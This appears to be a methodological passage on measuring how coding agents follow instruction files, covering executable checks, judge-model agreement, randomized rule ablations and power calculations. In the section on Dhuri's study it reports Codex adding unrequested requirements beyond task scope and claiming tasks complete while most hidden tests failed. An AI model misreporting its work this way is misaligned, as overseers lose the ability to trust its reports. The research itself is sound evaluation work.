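A rule's adherence rate should be read alongside the number of times the rule applied. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, instructions split into always followed and never followed partly because 26.3% of them applied to only one commit, where the rate can only be 0% or 100%. About 89% of the remaining instructions also had rates of 0% or 100%, so single-commit instructions don't explain the whole split. But the median instruction applied to only three commits, so many of those rates are imprecise too.

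You can't tell from the finished files whether an agent followed some rules, even one as clear and concrete as "Run the linter." The researchers found 8,726 explicit, actionable instructions and obtained a validated script for 4,123 of them. Only about 2,050 of those applied to any commit in the data. Their adherence figures therefore cover roughly a quarter of the instructions, and few of those are about building and running the project.

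### Scoring with executable checks

The simplest check searches for a text pattern, but a search for `.then(` also matches a comment that mentions it. Checking the code's syntax tree avoids this error because the tree distinguishes function calls from comments. Checking process rules requires a log of the agent's commands. Gloaguen and colleagues used such logs to show how often agents ran the tools named in an instruction file.

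Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a tool that turns an instruction file into executable checks. It first splits the file along its headings, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" doesn't become a rule for the whole project. A language model rewrites each instruction so that it makes sense alone and sorts it into one of four groups, each with its own kind of check:

- Rules about code become searches of the syntax tree.
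- Rules about commands become wrappers around programs such as `npm`, which inspect a command before it runs.
- Rules about which modules may depend on which become checks on a graph of the project's imports.
- Rules that require judgment go to a language model, which can only issue a warning.

When the agent breaks a rule, ContextCov blocks the command or reports the violation. A researcher who only wants to measure adherence should have its wrappers record commands without blocking them. The blocking message quotes the rule, so in a baseline arm it would give the agent the instruction that the researcher is withholding.

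Sharma tested ContextCov with GPT-5.2 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using instruction files generated from each project's documentation and settings. All three arms had the instruction file. One had nothing else, one added a language model that criticized the agent's work, and one added ContextCov's checks. In the two arms with feedback, the agent could make up to five rounds of corrections.

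| | File only | With a model critic | With executable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code with no violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |

Adherence rose from 67.0% to 88.3% partly because the checks that gave the agent feedback also produced the adherence score. They acted like a visible test suite, and separate checks that the agent never sees would give a fairer score. The 67.0% doesn't measure the effect of the instructions, because no arm ran without the file and the agent may have followed many of the rules by default.

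Executable checks can also be wrong. Human annotators reviewed 384 of the violations that ContextCov's checks found in existing code and judged 82.8% to be real. The review didn't measure how many violations the checks missed. ContextCov is designed to interpret ambiguous rules strictly, so it treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on three other package managers everywhere in the project. That may suit a guardrail, but in an experiment it counts actions as violations even when the developer wouldn't consider them violations.

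*SWE-NFI* uses 92 Python rules, all checkable by static analysis, such as a ban on wildcard imports or a limit on a function's complexity. It scores each rule as pass or fail, so an agent that removes nine of ten wildcard imports shows no improvement on that rule.

Xue and colleagues first check whether the agent's edit preserved the code's behavior and report rule scores only for edits that pass. The best agent passed this check 70.0% of the time. This filter suits a benchmark of code cleanup, but it could mislead in an ablation. If a rule led the agent to break the code on the hardest tasks, those runs would be excluded, and adherence among the rest might rise.

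### Language-model judges and kappa

No script can check a rule like "Keep explanations concise", so most studies of adherence use a language model as a judge. In Harness-IF, 86.8% of verdicts involve a judge model, GPT-5.2, which scored each rule three times, and the majority verdict counted. Voting reduces random variation, but it can't correct a judge that consistently applies a rule too strictly or too loosely.

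Huang and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 4.7 judge a sample of the same results. The two judges agreed on 62.1% of the 116 cases where both gave a usable verdict. That sounds fairly good, but two judges who usually answer "followed" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge gave its usual mix of verdicts at random. If two judges each answer "followed" 80% of the time, they will agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. If they actually agree on 84%, they have covered half the distance from 68% to 100%, so kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

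The agreement expected by chance in the table below follows from the published agreement and kappa:

| Comparison | Cases | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness-IF, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 116 | 62.1% | 55% | 0.163 |
| Harness-IF, automatic scoring and people | 919 | 69.0% | 36% | 0.515 |
| ContextCov, Claude Opus 4.5 and people | 384 | 85.4% | 63% | 0.61 |

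The original and replacement judges in Harness-IF agreed on 62.1% of 116 cases, only 7 points above chance. A rough 95% interval for kappa runs from about −0.03 to 0.36, so the data don't rule out chance agreement. Actual agreement may be lower, because the 62.1% excludes disagreements about whether a rule applied at all. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 verdicts and left out 84 because at least one judge found no opportunity for the rule to apply, lacked evidence or returned an error.

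The comparison with people is more encouraging, but it used an earlier version of the scoring, with five votes instead of three. Huang and colleagues no longer have the individual labels or a record of how they chose the sample, and they treat the comparison as qualified evidence only.

An unreliable judge usually makes an instruction's effect look smaller. Suppose a judge passes 90% of compliant runs but also 30% of violations. If a rule raises true adherence from 50% to 80%, the measured rates are 60% and 78%, so a 30-point effect looks like 18 points. In general, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by the difference between the judge's two pass rates (here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6). Researchers can estimate those rates by having people label a sample of runs, then correct the measured effect by dividing it by the difference.

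This correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors in both arms. That assumption may be wrong, because agents often mention the instruction file in their final message, and a judge that reads "as the project rules require" may be more lenient. The researcher should remove such remarks from the transcript and show the judge the rule and the evidence, but not which arm the run came from. The human labels should also cover runs from both arms.

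### One rule, four agents

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (November 2026), Sandeep Dhuri measured both bugs and task success. Dhuri built 20 small web applications, each with a three-step programming task and hidden tests written from the task's text. Claude Code worked on all 20, and three other agents worked on about 12 each. Each agent had no instruction file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of almost the same length with no checkable rule.

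Dhuri registered nine hypotheses and the analysis code before the first run. The main prediction was that the rules file would reduce certain kinds of bugs, such as unsafe database queries. Another was that it would lower the hidden-test pass rate by no more than 5 points.

| Hidden tests passed at the final step | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
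| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex's score fell by nearly a third with the rules file, while the other agents' scores barely changed. Codex scored perfectly with the neutral file, so the presence or length of a file cannot explain the drop.

The cause was a rule that told agents to require an idempotency key for requests that a client might send twice. The key is a label that lets a server recognize a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer again. The rule gave payment calls and webhooks as examples. Codex also required the key in parts of the applications where the task hadn't asked for one. The hidden tests never send a key, so Codex's code failed them in six of its 12 applications. Codex mentioned the added requirement in its messages for all six.

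The same file also required agents to implement exactly what each task specified and to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex followed the rule about keys but, on Dhuri's reading, broke the rule about scope. These runs count as "followed, failed" in a table for the first rule and "broken, failed" in a table for the second. A single adherence score for the whole file would not show that the two rules conflicted.

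Codex's own reports would also have been a poor measure of success. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, it reported the task complete even though more than half of the hidden tests failed. Codex had written its own tests and they passed, so Dhuri doesn't call this lying.

Dhuri could not test the main prediction because agents in all three arms wrote no bugs of the kinds that the automatic checkers look for, so the rules file had none to prevent. The checkers flagged 11 possible bugs without a file, 6 with the rules file and 14 with the neutral one. Dhuri read all 31 without knowing which arm they came from and found that every one was a false alarm. The drop from 11 to 6 is therefore not evidence that the rules reduced bugs.

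Each agent attempted each application only once per arm, so the study can't show how often Codex would read the rule the same way again. The drop is still too large and consistent to be ordinary variation. The 11 misleading reports come from only four applications, because later steps inherited the key requirement from the first, so they are closer to four observations than to 11.

The size of the loss also depends on Dhuri's judgment. Dhuri, who wrote the rules, the tasks and the tests, didn't plan the clash and settled it in favor of the task. If the tests had checked that the server rejects requests without a key, the other three agents would probably have lost points. The study is therefore good evidence that one sentence changed Codex's code, but weaker evidence that it made the code worse.

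Averaged over all four agents, the file lowered the pass rate by 7.7 points (95% interval 2.6 to 13.4), but this figure describes none of them well. Without Codex, the average drop was 1.3 points.

### Why compliant runs make a poor comparison group

A researcher with only one arm might try to learn what a rule does by comparing the runs that followed it with the runs that broke it. Sharma reports the numbers needed for this comparison in each ContextCov arm:

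| | Solved, no violations | Solved, with violations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| File only | 110 of 201 (55%) | 49 of 99 (49%) | 5 points |
| With a model critic | 85 of 151 (56%) | 72 of 149 (48%) | 8 points |
| With executable checks | 156 of 265 (59%) | 16 of 35 (46%) | 13 points |

Sharma suggests that violations contributed to failures in the first two arms but contributed little to those in the third. The table doesn't support that contrast, because the difference is largest in the third arm. None of the three differences is statistically significant (p = 0.39, 0.17 and 0.14).

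Even a clear difference wouldn't show that violations cause failures. Harder tasks usually need more code, which gives the agent more chances to break a rule. In a hypothetical set of tasks, half are small, with 5 chances to break a rule and a 70% success rate, and half are large, with 40 chances and a 35% success rate. The agent breaks a rule at 2% of its chances, and violations never affect whether it succeeds. About 67% of runs then have no violations, and 52.5% of all runs succeed, which is very close to the file-only arm. But the runs without violations succeed 58% of the time, and those with violations only 40%. This 18-point difference comes entirely from task size, and it is more than three times what Sharma observed.

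Success can also lead to adherence, because an agent that finds the bug quickly has time left to run the linter and update the changelog. For a rule like "Don't finish with a failing build", following the rule is almost the same as succeeding. Comparing runs on the same task removes differences in difficulty but not these problems. They also bias comparisons between runs that opened a skill and runs that didn't.

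Comparing whole arms avoids the problem because every task appears in each arm. ContextCov's checks gained 22 tasks and lost 9 compared with the file alone (p = 0.031), which is reasonable evidence that the feedback helped. Extra rounds of work alone probably don't explain the improvement, since the model critic used more rounds and brought no gain. But the comparison tests all the rules and the feedback together, so it can't show which rules mattered.

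### Randomizing single rules

A researcher can measure each rule separately by deciding at random, for every run, whether to include it. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did this for playbooks, which are lists of lessons that an agent writes for itself after each task. The agents shopped online, did household chores in a text game and wrote code to operate apps.

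The study didn't rely on the agent's own view of what helped, and one lesson shows why. The lesson was to always give a specific answer when marking a task as complete. A model that reviewed the runs tagged it as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. But many tasks called for no answer, and the agent gave one on 69.0% of those tasks with lessons like this in the prompt, compared with 37.5% without them. The group of lessons that contained it lowered success more than any other group. The reviewing model saw only runs with the lesson, so it could tell that the agent followed the lesson but not what would have happened without it.

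In the experiment, Pham and colleagues divided each playbook into eight groups of related lessons and flipped a virtual coin for each group before each run. The estimated effect of a group is

$$\hat{\theta}_j = \bar{y}_{\text{with } j} - \bar{y}_{\text{without } j},$$

the average success of runs that included group $j$ minus the average success of runs that didn't, with comparisons made within tasks. Because a coin decided, neither the difficulty of the task nor the agent's behavior during the run can influence which runs include the group. The other groups are also equally common on both sides.

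This design is efficient because every run provides information about every group. Removing one of $m$ groups at a time takes $(m+1)/2$ times as many runs for the same precision. That is 4.5 times as many for eight groups and 9.5 times for a file with 18 rules, like the one Zhang and colleagues tested.

Like a Shapley value, the estimate averages over many combinations of rules, so it doesn't show how much performance would drop if one rule were removed from the full file. The researcher should therefore test the final set of rules together. Pham and colleagues did this on new practice tasks, comparing their shortened playbooks with the full ones and with no playbook, then using whichever did best. Average success was 66.9 with this method, compared with 55.5 with the full playbook and 54.1 with none. Some of that gain comes from writing several playbooks and choosing among them, not from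 the randomized experiment.

A single rule's effect on task success is hard to measure even with this design. With 400 runs and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of each estimate is about 5 percentage points, larger than most rules' likely effects. This is why Pham and colleagues tested groups of lessons. Effects on adherence are often much larger, so the same 400 runs may show clearly that a rule changed the agent's behavior but leave its effect on success uncertain.

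When both effects are measurable, the researcher can divide the rule's effect on success by its effect on adherence, as with skills that an agent may or may not open. If including a rule raises adherence by 60 percentage points and success by 3, and the rule affects success only through adherence, then compliance raises the success rate by 5 points on average (3/0.6) in the additional compliant runs.

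## How many tasks and runs these designs need

If a rule raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, a study with 400 runs and a standard error of 5 points would detect the effect only about half the time. A study's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Its minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect it has an 80% chance of detecting. A researcher can estimate both before the first run.

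### From discordant tasks to a sample size

In a paired design with one run per arm, the difference on a task is +1 if the agent solves it only with the instruction, −1 if it solves it only without it, and 0 otherwise. Let $d$ be the average difference and $q$ the share of discordant tasks, meaning those with a nonzero difference. The squared differences average $q$, so the variance of the differences is $q - d^2$, which equals $q$ if the instruction has no effect.

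McNemar's test calls a result significant, to a close approximation, when the observed difference exceeds $1.96\sqrt{q/n}$ over $n$ tasks. To clear that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

$$d = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}} + 0.84\sqrt{\frac{q-d^2}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q} + 0.84\sqrt{q-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}.$$

When Zhang and colleagues compared random rules with no rules, 16 of the 58 tasks were discordant, so $q$ = 0.276. The table gives the number of tasks needed at that rate and at a rate of 14%:

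| True effect | Tasks if 27.6% are discordant | Tasks if 14% are discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8 points | 111 | 55 |
| 10 points | 214 | 107 |
| 5 points | 864 | 437 |

The random rules raised success by 13.8 points, and a study of 58 tasks would detect a true effect of that size a little over 40% of the time. The tasks must also be borderline, and finding 111 of them at the rate Zhang and colleagues did (58 in 500) would take a pool of about 960 tasks, nearly twice the size of SWE-bench Verified.

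Planning for a 13.8-point gain would be optimistic, because that was the largest gain among seven rule files compared against the same unusually low baseline. The gain was 3.5 points against the study's other baseline, and detecting a gain of that size would take about 1,800 borderline tasks.

The required number of tasks is roughly proportional to $q$, the share of discordant tasks, which a small study estimates poorly. If 16 of 58 tasks are discordant, the true share could plausibly be between 18% and 40%, so detecting a 10-point difference could require from 140 to 310 tasks.

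Much of $q$ is noise, so running the baseline arm twice gives a first estimate of it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) did this for seven models in three coding harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks it used from SWE-bench Verified, the median pair of identical runs disagreed on 13% of tasks, the same as the median pair of runs in different harnesses. On a larger set of easier tasks, identical runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash disagreed on only 6% to 8%.

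The minimum detectable effect therefore depends on which conditions are compared as well as on the number of tasks. For systems that answer questions about videos, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) treats a 3.0-point gain between methods that rarely disagreed as more informative than a 3.5-point gain between methods that disagreed more often.

Measuring adherence often takes far fewer tasks than measuring task success because the effects are larger. The changelog rule in the earlier example raised adherence from 5% to 65%. If those rates apply to every task, the formula gives about 11 tasks. For the testing rule, which raised adherence from 90% to 96%, it gives about 285.

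### Small studies and exaggerated effects

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is unreliable when there are few discordant tasks. Liu and Han calculated exact power for a discordant rate of 14% and found that a study with fewer than 55 tasks cannot reach 80% power, however large the difference. Significance requires at least six discordant tasks, and studies that small would too often have fewer. A study with 45 tasks has a 50% chance of detecting a 12.9-point difference. With 447 tasks, the minimum detectable effect is 5.2 points, slightly more than the formula's 4.9.

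*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates power for the most favorable case, in which a change fixes some tasks and never breaks any. With 60 tasks, a change that fixes 5% of them would produce a significant result only 7.9% of the time, and 80% power would require 157 tasks. This is far fewer than the 864 in the table because every discordant task favors the change.

With 60 tasks, the smallest observed difference that can be significant is 10 points (six tasks). The same paper calls this the minimum detectable effect, but a change that truly fixes 10% of tasks would produce a difference that large only 56% of the time. Reaching 80% power requires a true effect of about 13 points.

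Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 16 discordant tasks out of 58, McNemar's test needs a split of at least 13 to 3 to reach significance, which is a difference of 17 percentage points. If the true effect is 5 points, a study with such a split overstates it more than threefold. A developer who reads only the significant results from small studies will overestimate the effect of instruction files.

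### Miller's formula for repeated runs

The formula above allows one run per arm on each task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general version for arms A and B with $K_A$ and $K_B$ runs per task:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the effect the study should detect. For a two-sided test at 0.05 with 80% power, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84, so the first factor is 7.84. The other terms describe two kinds of variation.

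- $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances between runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. A task that the agent solves with probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p$ = 0.5 and zero for a task it always solves. Averaging $K$ runs divides this variance by $K$.
- $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true effect between tasks. It is zero if the instruction helps every task equally and large if it rescues some tasks and ruins others. More runs of the same tasks don't reduce it.

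With one run per arm, the three terms add up to $q - d^2$, and the two formulas nearly agree.

The gain from pairing comes from $\omega^2$, which Miller writes as

$$\omega^2 = \text{Var}(x_A) + \text{Var}(x_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B),$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are a task's true success rates in the two arms. Running the same tasks in both arms makes the covariance positive, which cancels most of the spread in difficulty.

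In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% in each arm and correlate at 0.5 between arms. Pairing then halves the variance of the difference between arms, from 1/6 to 1/12. Miller gives the paired variance as 1/9, an arithmetic error that carries over into the later examples. With the correct value, detecting a 3-point difference with no run-to-run noise would take about 727 tasks, not the 969 in the paper. The two arms of an instruction ablation use the same agent, so their success rates should usually have a correlation well above 0.5.

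Pairing helps most when combined with repeated runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives figures for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Either pairing or averaging repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to remove run-to-run noise, unless the lower temperature is the one under study, because doing so can turn noise within tasks into differences between tasks. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token. At temperature 0 it always gives its most likely answer, so if it used to get a question right 60% of the time, it now gets it right every time. The variance between questions triples in this example.

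An instruction's effect can change in the same way. On such questions, rounding turns a rule's 10-point gain into 100 points if success rises from 45% to 55%, and into zero if it rises from 60% to 70%. Scores for an agent that takes dozens of steps won't round this neatly, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied between runs at temperature 0. But the effect measured at temperature 0 may differ from the one developers would see at the usual setting.

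### When repeated runs help

Repeats reduce only the $\sigma^2$ terms, so they help more when those terms make up a larger share of the variance. The table shows two invented cases, both with a total variance of 0.26 at one run per arm. The standard deviation of the true effect between tasks is 10 points in the first case ($\omega^2$ = 0.01) and 40 points in the second ($\omega^2$ = 0.16). The goal in both is to detect an average effect of 10 points.

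| Runs per arm on each task | Tasks, similar effects | Total runs | Tasks, varied effects | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | 408 | 204 | 408 |
| 3 | 74 | 444 | 152 | 912 |
| 10 | 28 | 560 | 134 | 2,680 |

If effects are similar across tasks, repeating each task ten times lets a study drop most of its tasks with a modest increase in total runs. If effects vary widely, the study would still need about 126 tasks, even with unlimited repeats.

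In both cases, one run per arm takes the fewest runs in total. Repeats are worthwhile when new tasks are scarce or expensive, as they often are when someone has to build an environment and check the hidden tests. If a task costs $c_t$ to build and each pair of runs costs $c_r$, the cheapest number of repeats is about

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{\omega^2}}.$$

If a task costs 25 times as much as a pair of runs, this gives 25 repeats for the similar effects above and 4 for the varied ones.

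Khatri used a simulation to estimate how large a study of context files must be. A simulated study with 17 tasks and three runs per arm detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect with 80% power would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

In Khatri's simulation with 17 tasks, increasing the repeats from three to ten raised the power to detect a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. That made the effect as easy to detect as a 30-point effect was with three repeats. These results contradict Khatri's conclusion that adding repeats "barely helps" because differences between tasks dominate.

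A possible explanation, in Miller's terms, is that $\omega^2$ was close to zero in the simulation, so nearly all the noise came from repeated runs. If $\omega^2$ were exactly zero, going from three runs to ten would cut the standard error by 45% and the detectable effect from 30 points to about 16. The simulation improved at least that much. Under the same assumption, detecting a 10-point effect would take roughly 36–60 tasks with ten runs each, instead of 120–200 with three, for about the same total number of runs.

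The simulation doesn't support Khatri's advice to add tasks, but the advice may still be right for real instruction files. A file with one crucial fact might greatly change the results on a few tasks and have no effect on the rest, which would make $\omega^2$ large. Many of Khatri's tasks also always passed or always failed, and repeating those reveals very little.

Wang's measurements suggest that run-to-run noise is often larger than the noise from the choice of tasks. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, testing successive versions of each on SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from randomness in the answers was about six times the standard error from the choice of tasks. Averaging over five consecutive versions raised the difference between the two training runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Two arms of an instruction ablation are also closely related,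 although an instruction might affect tasks less evenly than a change in training does.

A researcher who cares only about the tasks being tested can leave out $\omega^2$. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and a 1-point gain about 36. The standard formula gives the same figures, as runs per arm, when the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points. These figures apply to claims about those 500 tasks. A developer deciding whether to keep a rule usually wants to know how it will affect future tasks, and that estimate must include $\omega^2$.

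To estimate the terms, a researcher needs a pilot with at least two runs per arm on each task. The variance between runs of the same task within each arm gives $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$. To get $\omega^2$, the researcher computes the difference between the two arms' averages on each task, takes the variance of those differences across tasks, and subtracts $\sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B$.

### Thirteen repeats of 36 tasks

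Treating every repeat as an independent observation makes a study look far more precise than it is. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. In June and July 2026, seven models tried to correct R scripts using reviewer comments that were either in a plain list or attached to quoted lines of code. Each model attempted 36 tasks 13 times in each arm, which made 468 pairs of runs per model.

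The design effect is the factor by which correlation between repeats inflates the variance. With $m$ repeats per task it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in the paired differences that comes from differences between tasks. In Miller's terms, with single runs paired across arms, $\rho = \omega^2/(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)$. With 13 repeats, the design effect is $1 + 12\rho$. Dividing the 468 pairs by it gives the number of independent pairs they are worth:

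| Model and outcome | Correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, correctness | 0.11 | 2.4 | 195 |
| Gemma 4 26B, correctness | 0.36 | 5.4 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, output tokens | 0.78 | 10.3 | 45 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, correctness | 0.95 | 12.4 | 38 |

The last 12 repeats added almost nothing for Qwen3-Coder. The attached comments raised its share of correct runs by 83 percentage points on scripts of 500 to 1,000 lines, so one pair of runs was probably enough to show the effect on many tasks. The repeats were much more useful for Llama 3.1, so the right number depends on the model and the outcome as well as the tasks.

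Lamberti's planning calculation assumed that pairs were independent, so it didn't apply to the final analysis. That analysis averages the repeats and compares the arms over 36 tasks. Its minimum detectable effect for correctness ranges from about 3 to 21 points, depending on the model. Lamberti also divided the tasks by length into six groups of six. A sign-flip test on six tasks can't give a p-value below 0.031, so the study doesn't test the groups separately.

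*ParanoiaEval* (2026), a study of unnecessary defensive code, uses the same remedy. It has 200 pairs of tasks with three runs under each condition. The analysis averages the three runs first, and its permutation test swaps all three together, so the sample size stays at 200.

### Functions, sessions and repositories

Observations within a session can also be correlated. McMillan scored 16,050 functions for a required comment, but these came from 1,650 sessions. An agent that has forgotten the rule may omit the comment from several functions in a row, so those omissions are closer to one observation than to several. If a session has 10 functions with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the design effect is 3.7, so they provide less information than three independent functions would.

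McMillan's main analysis accounts for this with a mixed-effects model, which lets average adherence differ between sessions and between tasks. For file size, the smallest corrected p-value was 0.077 in tests that treated functions as independent, while a test that used one average per session gave 0.69. The tests don't make quite the same comparison, but the gap shows how much stronger the evidence can look when each function counts as a separate observation.

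In a simulation based on the mixed-effects model, McMillan's design had at least 98% power to detect a 15-point shift with 50 sessions per version of the files. Power to detect a 10-point shift ranged from 70% for file size to 99% for position and contradicting lines. These figures apply better to the five tasks in the main project than to coding in general, because in the model average adherence varies by task but moving or lengthening the file has the same effect on every task. If that effect varies, more sessions on the same five tasks won't show what it would be on other tasks.

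Tasks from the same repository can be correlated too, especially in this field, because they share the instruction file under test. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such groups. For paired differences $D_i$ with average $\bar{D}$ and clusters $c$, the formula is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\left(\sum_{i\in c}(D_i-\bar{D})\right)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds up how far each task in a cluster differs from the average. Independent differences tend to cancel, but if one repository's file helps most of its tasks and another's hurts most of its own, the differences add up within each cluster and the standard error grows. On DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error of a model's score.

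Gloaguen and colleagues' 138 tasks came from 12 repositories. If the effects within a repository had a correlation of only 0.1, the 138 tasks would give about as much precision as 67 independent tasks. Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are a dozen clusters or fewer, so adding repositories would help more than adding tasks from the same ones.

### Showing that an instruction does nothing

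An equivalence test like Khatri's needs a margin, which should be the smallest effect that would matter. In the usual procedure, two one-sided tests, researchers conclude equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect lies inside the margin.

Liu and Han compared Claude Code with the much simpler mini-SWE-agent this way. Averaged over four models, the difference in success was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2, so the whole interval lies within a margin of 2 points. They originally set the margin at 10 points and tightened it to 5 after seeing how precise the larger task set was. Researchers should normally fix the margin before the runs, but tightening it is less worrying than widening it because it makes the claim harder to support.

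If the true effect is zero, the number of tasks needed for 80% power is about

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.28)^2\,q}{m^2},$$

where $m$ is the margin. At $q$ = 0.276, this gives about 236 tasks for a margin of 10 points and 945 for a margin of 5. Repeats reduce these numbers under the same conditions as before.

Researchers can easily overestimate what a design will establish. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) plans an experiment with 288 paired states from 144 tasks, each run three times per arm. An earlier draft gave the experiment's minimum detectable effect as 4 to 5 points, but the corrected figure is 8 to 10. The planned 5-point margins would need about 1,500 effective pairs, but only 400 to 550 are available.

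Khatri's equivalence bounds are much tighter than expected from the simulation because they come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed tasks. Most of those tasks showed no difference between arms, so most of the new samples also showed little difference. The bootstrap can't detect a large effect of the file on a kind of task that wasn't among the 15 or 17.

A strong Bayes factor for no effect can take even more tasks. McMillan's method of calculating one compares how plausible a zero effect was before the data with how plausible it is afterward. If the estimate comes out at exactly zero, the evidence in favor of no effect is roughly

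$$\sqrt{1+\frac{s^2}{SE^2}}\ \text{to 1},$$

where $s$ is the typical size of the effect under the alternative hypothesis. To get 10-to-1 evidence against effects of around 10 points, a study needs a standard error of about 1 point, which takes roughly 2,700 tasks at $q$ = 0.276. Evidence of 3 to 1 takes about 220. If the alternative is an effect of around 30 points, about 300 tasks are enough for 10 to 1.

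### When the event never happens

Some rules exist to prevent rare failures, such as leaking a password or deleting data, and a study may observe no such failures in either arm. If a failure has probability $r$ in each run, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on $r$ of about $3/n$. The failure rate could therefore be near 20% if a study sees no failures in 15 runs, or 1% if it sees none in 300.

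The same bound applies to rescued tasks. If an instruction file turned failure into success on one task in ten, a sample of 15 tasks would contain no such task about 21% of the time.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* had 56 pairs of runs, with and without the rules file, and none contained a real bug of the targeted kinds. If the runs were independent, the baseline bug rate could still be as high as about 5%, and the file might prevent every one of those bugs. But the pairs came from only 20 applications. If some applications are much more prone to such bugs than others, 20 is the safer sample size, and the baseline rate could be as high as about 14%.

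McMillan's baseline has the same problem with functions. None of the 524 functions contained the marker, which gives an upper limit of 0.73% on its rate if each function is independent. But the functions came from 50 sessions, and counting sessions instead gives a limit of about 6%. The difference hardly matters for an arbitrary marker, but it would for a security flaw that an agent might repeat throughout a session.

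Detecting a reduction takes many more runs than seeing the event once. If a rule lowers the share of sessions with a serious bug from 5% to 1%, detecting that drop requires about 290 tasks, according to the sample-size formula. Tasks designed to provoke the bug can reduce that number, but the result then describes only how the rule works on those tasks and doesn't show how often it will matter in ordinary use.

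### Testing many rules

The Bonferroni correction limits false positives across several tests by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 18 rules and one test per rule, each test must reach p below 0.05/18, or 0.0028. At $q$ = 0.276, detecting a 10-point effect at that threshold takes about 400 tasks, compared with 214 at 0.05.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, removing a rule would have reached that level only if it changed the results on at least ten of the 35 tasks, all in the same direction, which is a drop or gain of 29 percentage points. In their strongest result, removing a rule changed the results on seven tasks.

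Two common alternatives are less strict. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the rules that pass. This may suit a developer who is looking for promising rules and will test them again. If the developer then tests only the leading rule on new tasks, that test doesn't need a correction for the 17 dropped rules.

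The number of tasks needed grows slowly with the number of comparisons. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) compares 13 configurations in 78 pairs. At the strictest level of its Holm correction, the minimum detectable effect is 4.26 standard errors, compared with 2.80 for a single test, so detecting the same effect would take about 2.3 times as many tasks. The smallest score differences that its single-run comparisons could detect ranged from 0.115 to 0.266.

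Even a large benchmark may not separate models with similar scores. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a software library for these calculations, reanalyzed the published scores of nine models on 14,042 exam questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because only overall scores were public. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

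### Comparing two effects

Testing whether an instruction helps one agent more than another requires testing the difference between the two effects. A common mistake is to infer a difference because only one effect is significant. If the effects are 12 and 6 points, each with a standard error of 5, only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 6 points with a standard error of about 7, which is not significant.

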